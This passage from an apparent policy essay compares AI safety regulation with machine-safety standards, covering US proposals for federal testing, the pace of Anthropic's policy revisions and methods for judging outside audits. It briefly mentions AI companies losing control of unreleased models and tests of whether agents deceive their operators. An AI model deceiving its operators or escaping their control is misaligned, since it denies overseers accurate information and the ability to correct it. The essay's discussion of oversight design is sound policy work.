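| EU AI Act | The developer by notifying the Commission, or the Commission itself | Demand documents and evaluate the model, as Commission staff or appointed experts | Restriction or recall of the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

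### Should the government set the standards?

Twenty organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, want the government, rather than AI companies, to set and enforce mandatory safety standards. In a letter to the Senate of September 16, 2026, they also ask for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further (ARI, 2026). They argue that AI companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure reveals only what the companies allow.

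Three weeks later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework along similar lines. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set the standards, with stricter oversight for models that show dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves. Government agencies and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested dividing the testing by expertise, so that national security agencies might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside specialists might test whether agents deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text yet, and its penalties are undecided.

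The Trump administration's proposed national framework would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, also complains of a patchwork of state laws, but he would like a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on. Such an agreement can work quickly. The Accord's companies set their first deadlines about two months after signing, while Cantwell's framework was still a list of principles.

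The best argument against government-set standards comes from people who favor oversight. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in something ineffective, but waiting may leave people unprotected. For example, a NIST standard written in 2024 might have required Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped that October. The companies also have much of the technical knowledge.

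This is a good argument against putting detailed tests into law, but a weak one for letting companies decide whether they have passed. European machinery law treats these as separate questions. Schulmeister and Vees explain that its safety requirements are binding, but a maker may depart from the standards if it can prove that its product meets those requirements. They add that a standard saying only "The laser product has to be safe" would give makers complete freedom but would not help them.

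People from industry write many of the details of machine safety standards. Roberta Nelson Shea led the committee for the new robot standard while working for a robot maker. But her employer cannot change the standard alone, and it is accountable to regulators if one of its robots is unsafe. AI companies could similarly help write tests without making the final decision about their own models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the president's June 2026 order creating a system of federal review for new models, and OpenAI called for safety frameworks to develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). Industry pressure had already weakened the order, though. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days for its review, and the signed version allows 30. According to an adviser cited by PPC Land, the president delayed signing after pushback from the investor David Sacks,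 a former White House adviser on AI, among others.

### Eight years and 134 days

The 2025 robot standard took nearly eight years to revise and replaced a 2011 edition, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026 and had revised it four times by July 8, an average of one revision every 34 days. At that rate, Anthropic would revise its policy almost 90 times in the period it took to revise the robot standard.

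The slow process gives national committees time to object to drafts, and a factory can design a work cell around a figure that will still apply in five years. But errors also last longer. The Fraunhofer researchers proposed much lower pain limits in 2019, and the 2025 edition still has the old ones. If Fraunhofer is right, workers will be exposed to harder knocks than the committee intended until the next revision.

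AI would change far more in eight years than the human body does. Even the two years the Commission has for its machinery rules is a long time in AI development. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months held from July 2026 to August 2028, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold.

Anthropic can revise its policy quickly, which let it drop requirements that made little sense but also makes it hard to hold the company to any requirement. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The change may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but a standards committee would have had to explain it to people outside the company and give them time to object. Anthropic's board has to approve each revision, in consultation with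 the trust, and the company publishes a list of changes by the day they take effect. A reviewer who checks the year starting in February 2026 will have at least five versions of the policy to check it against.

ISO partly avoided the delay by first publishing its force limits for robots as a technical specification, a provisional document that is quicker to produce than a full standard. AI law could similarly keep a few duties stable, such as independent testing and incident reporting, and let a public body update the tests every few months. Companies would know what they had to do, and outsiders would see each change before it took effect.

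### How to tell whether outside checking works

An outside check can fail even when the law requires it, because an auditor who sees mainly what the company chooses to show can miss a great deal. The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the notified body it paid, certified its quality system. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010.

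NIST avoided this problem by choosing laser pointers at random. An AI auditor could similarly test models through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the company which accounts it was using. This would not work for models that only employees can use, so the auditor would also need the right to inspect those models at short notice.

Agreement between auditors and companies is weak evidence that reviews matter. If auditors approved twenty classifications in a row, the companies might have been right every time, or the auditors might have been lenient. Disagreements are more informative. METR's reviewers, for example, thought Anthropic might have met the automated R&D threshold months before the company announced it. It would be stronger evidence if a company moved a model to a stricter class because of such a review.

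Two auditors who examine the same model separately can also estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose one finds 20 serious problems and the other finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's problems, so it probably finds about half of all problems, and the total is about

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 25 different problems, which leaves about five undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If the auditors tend to miss the same kinds of problems, the estimate of undiscovered problems will be too low, and later incidents would reveal this. Outside checking would deserve trust if, over several generations of models, few serious incidents came from problems the auditors had missed. To find out, somebody would have to publish the auditors' findings alongside the incidents that followed, and none of the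 Accord's December and January deadlines covers that.
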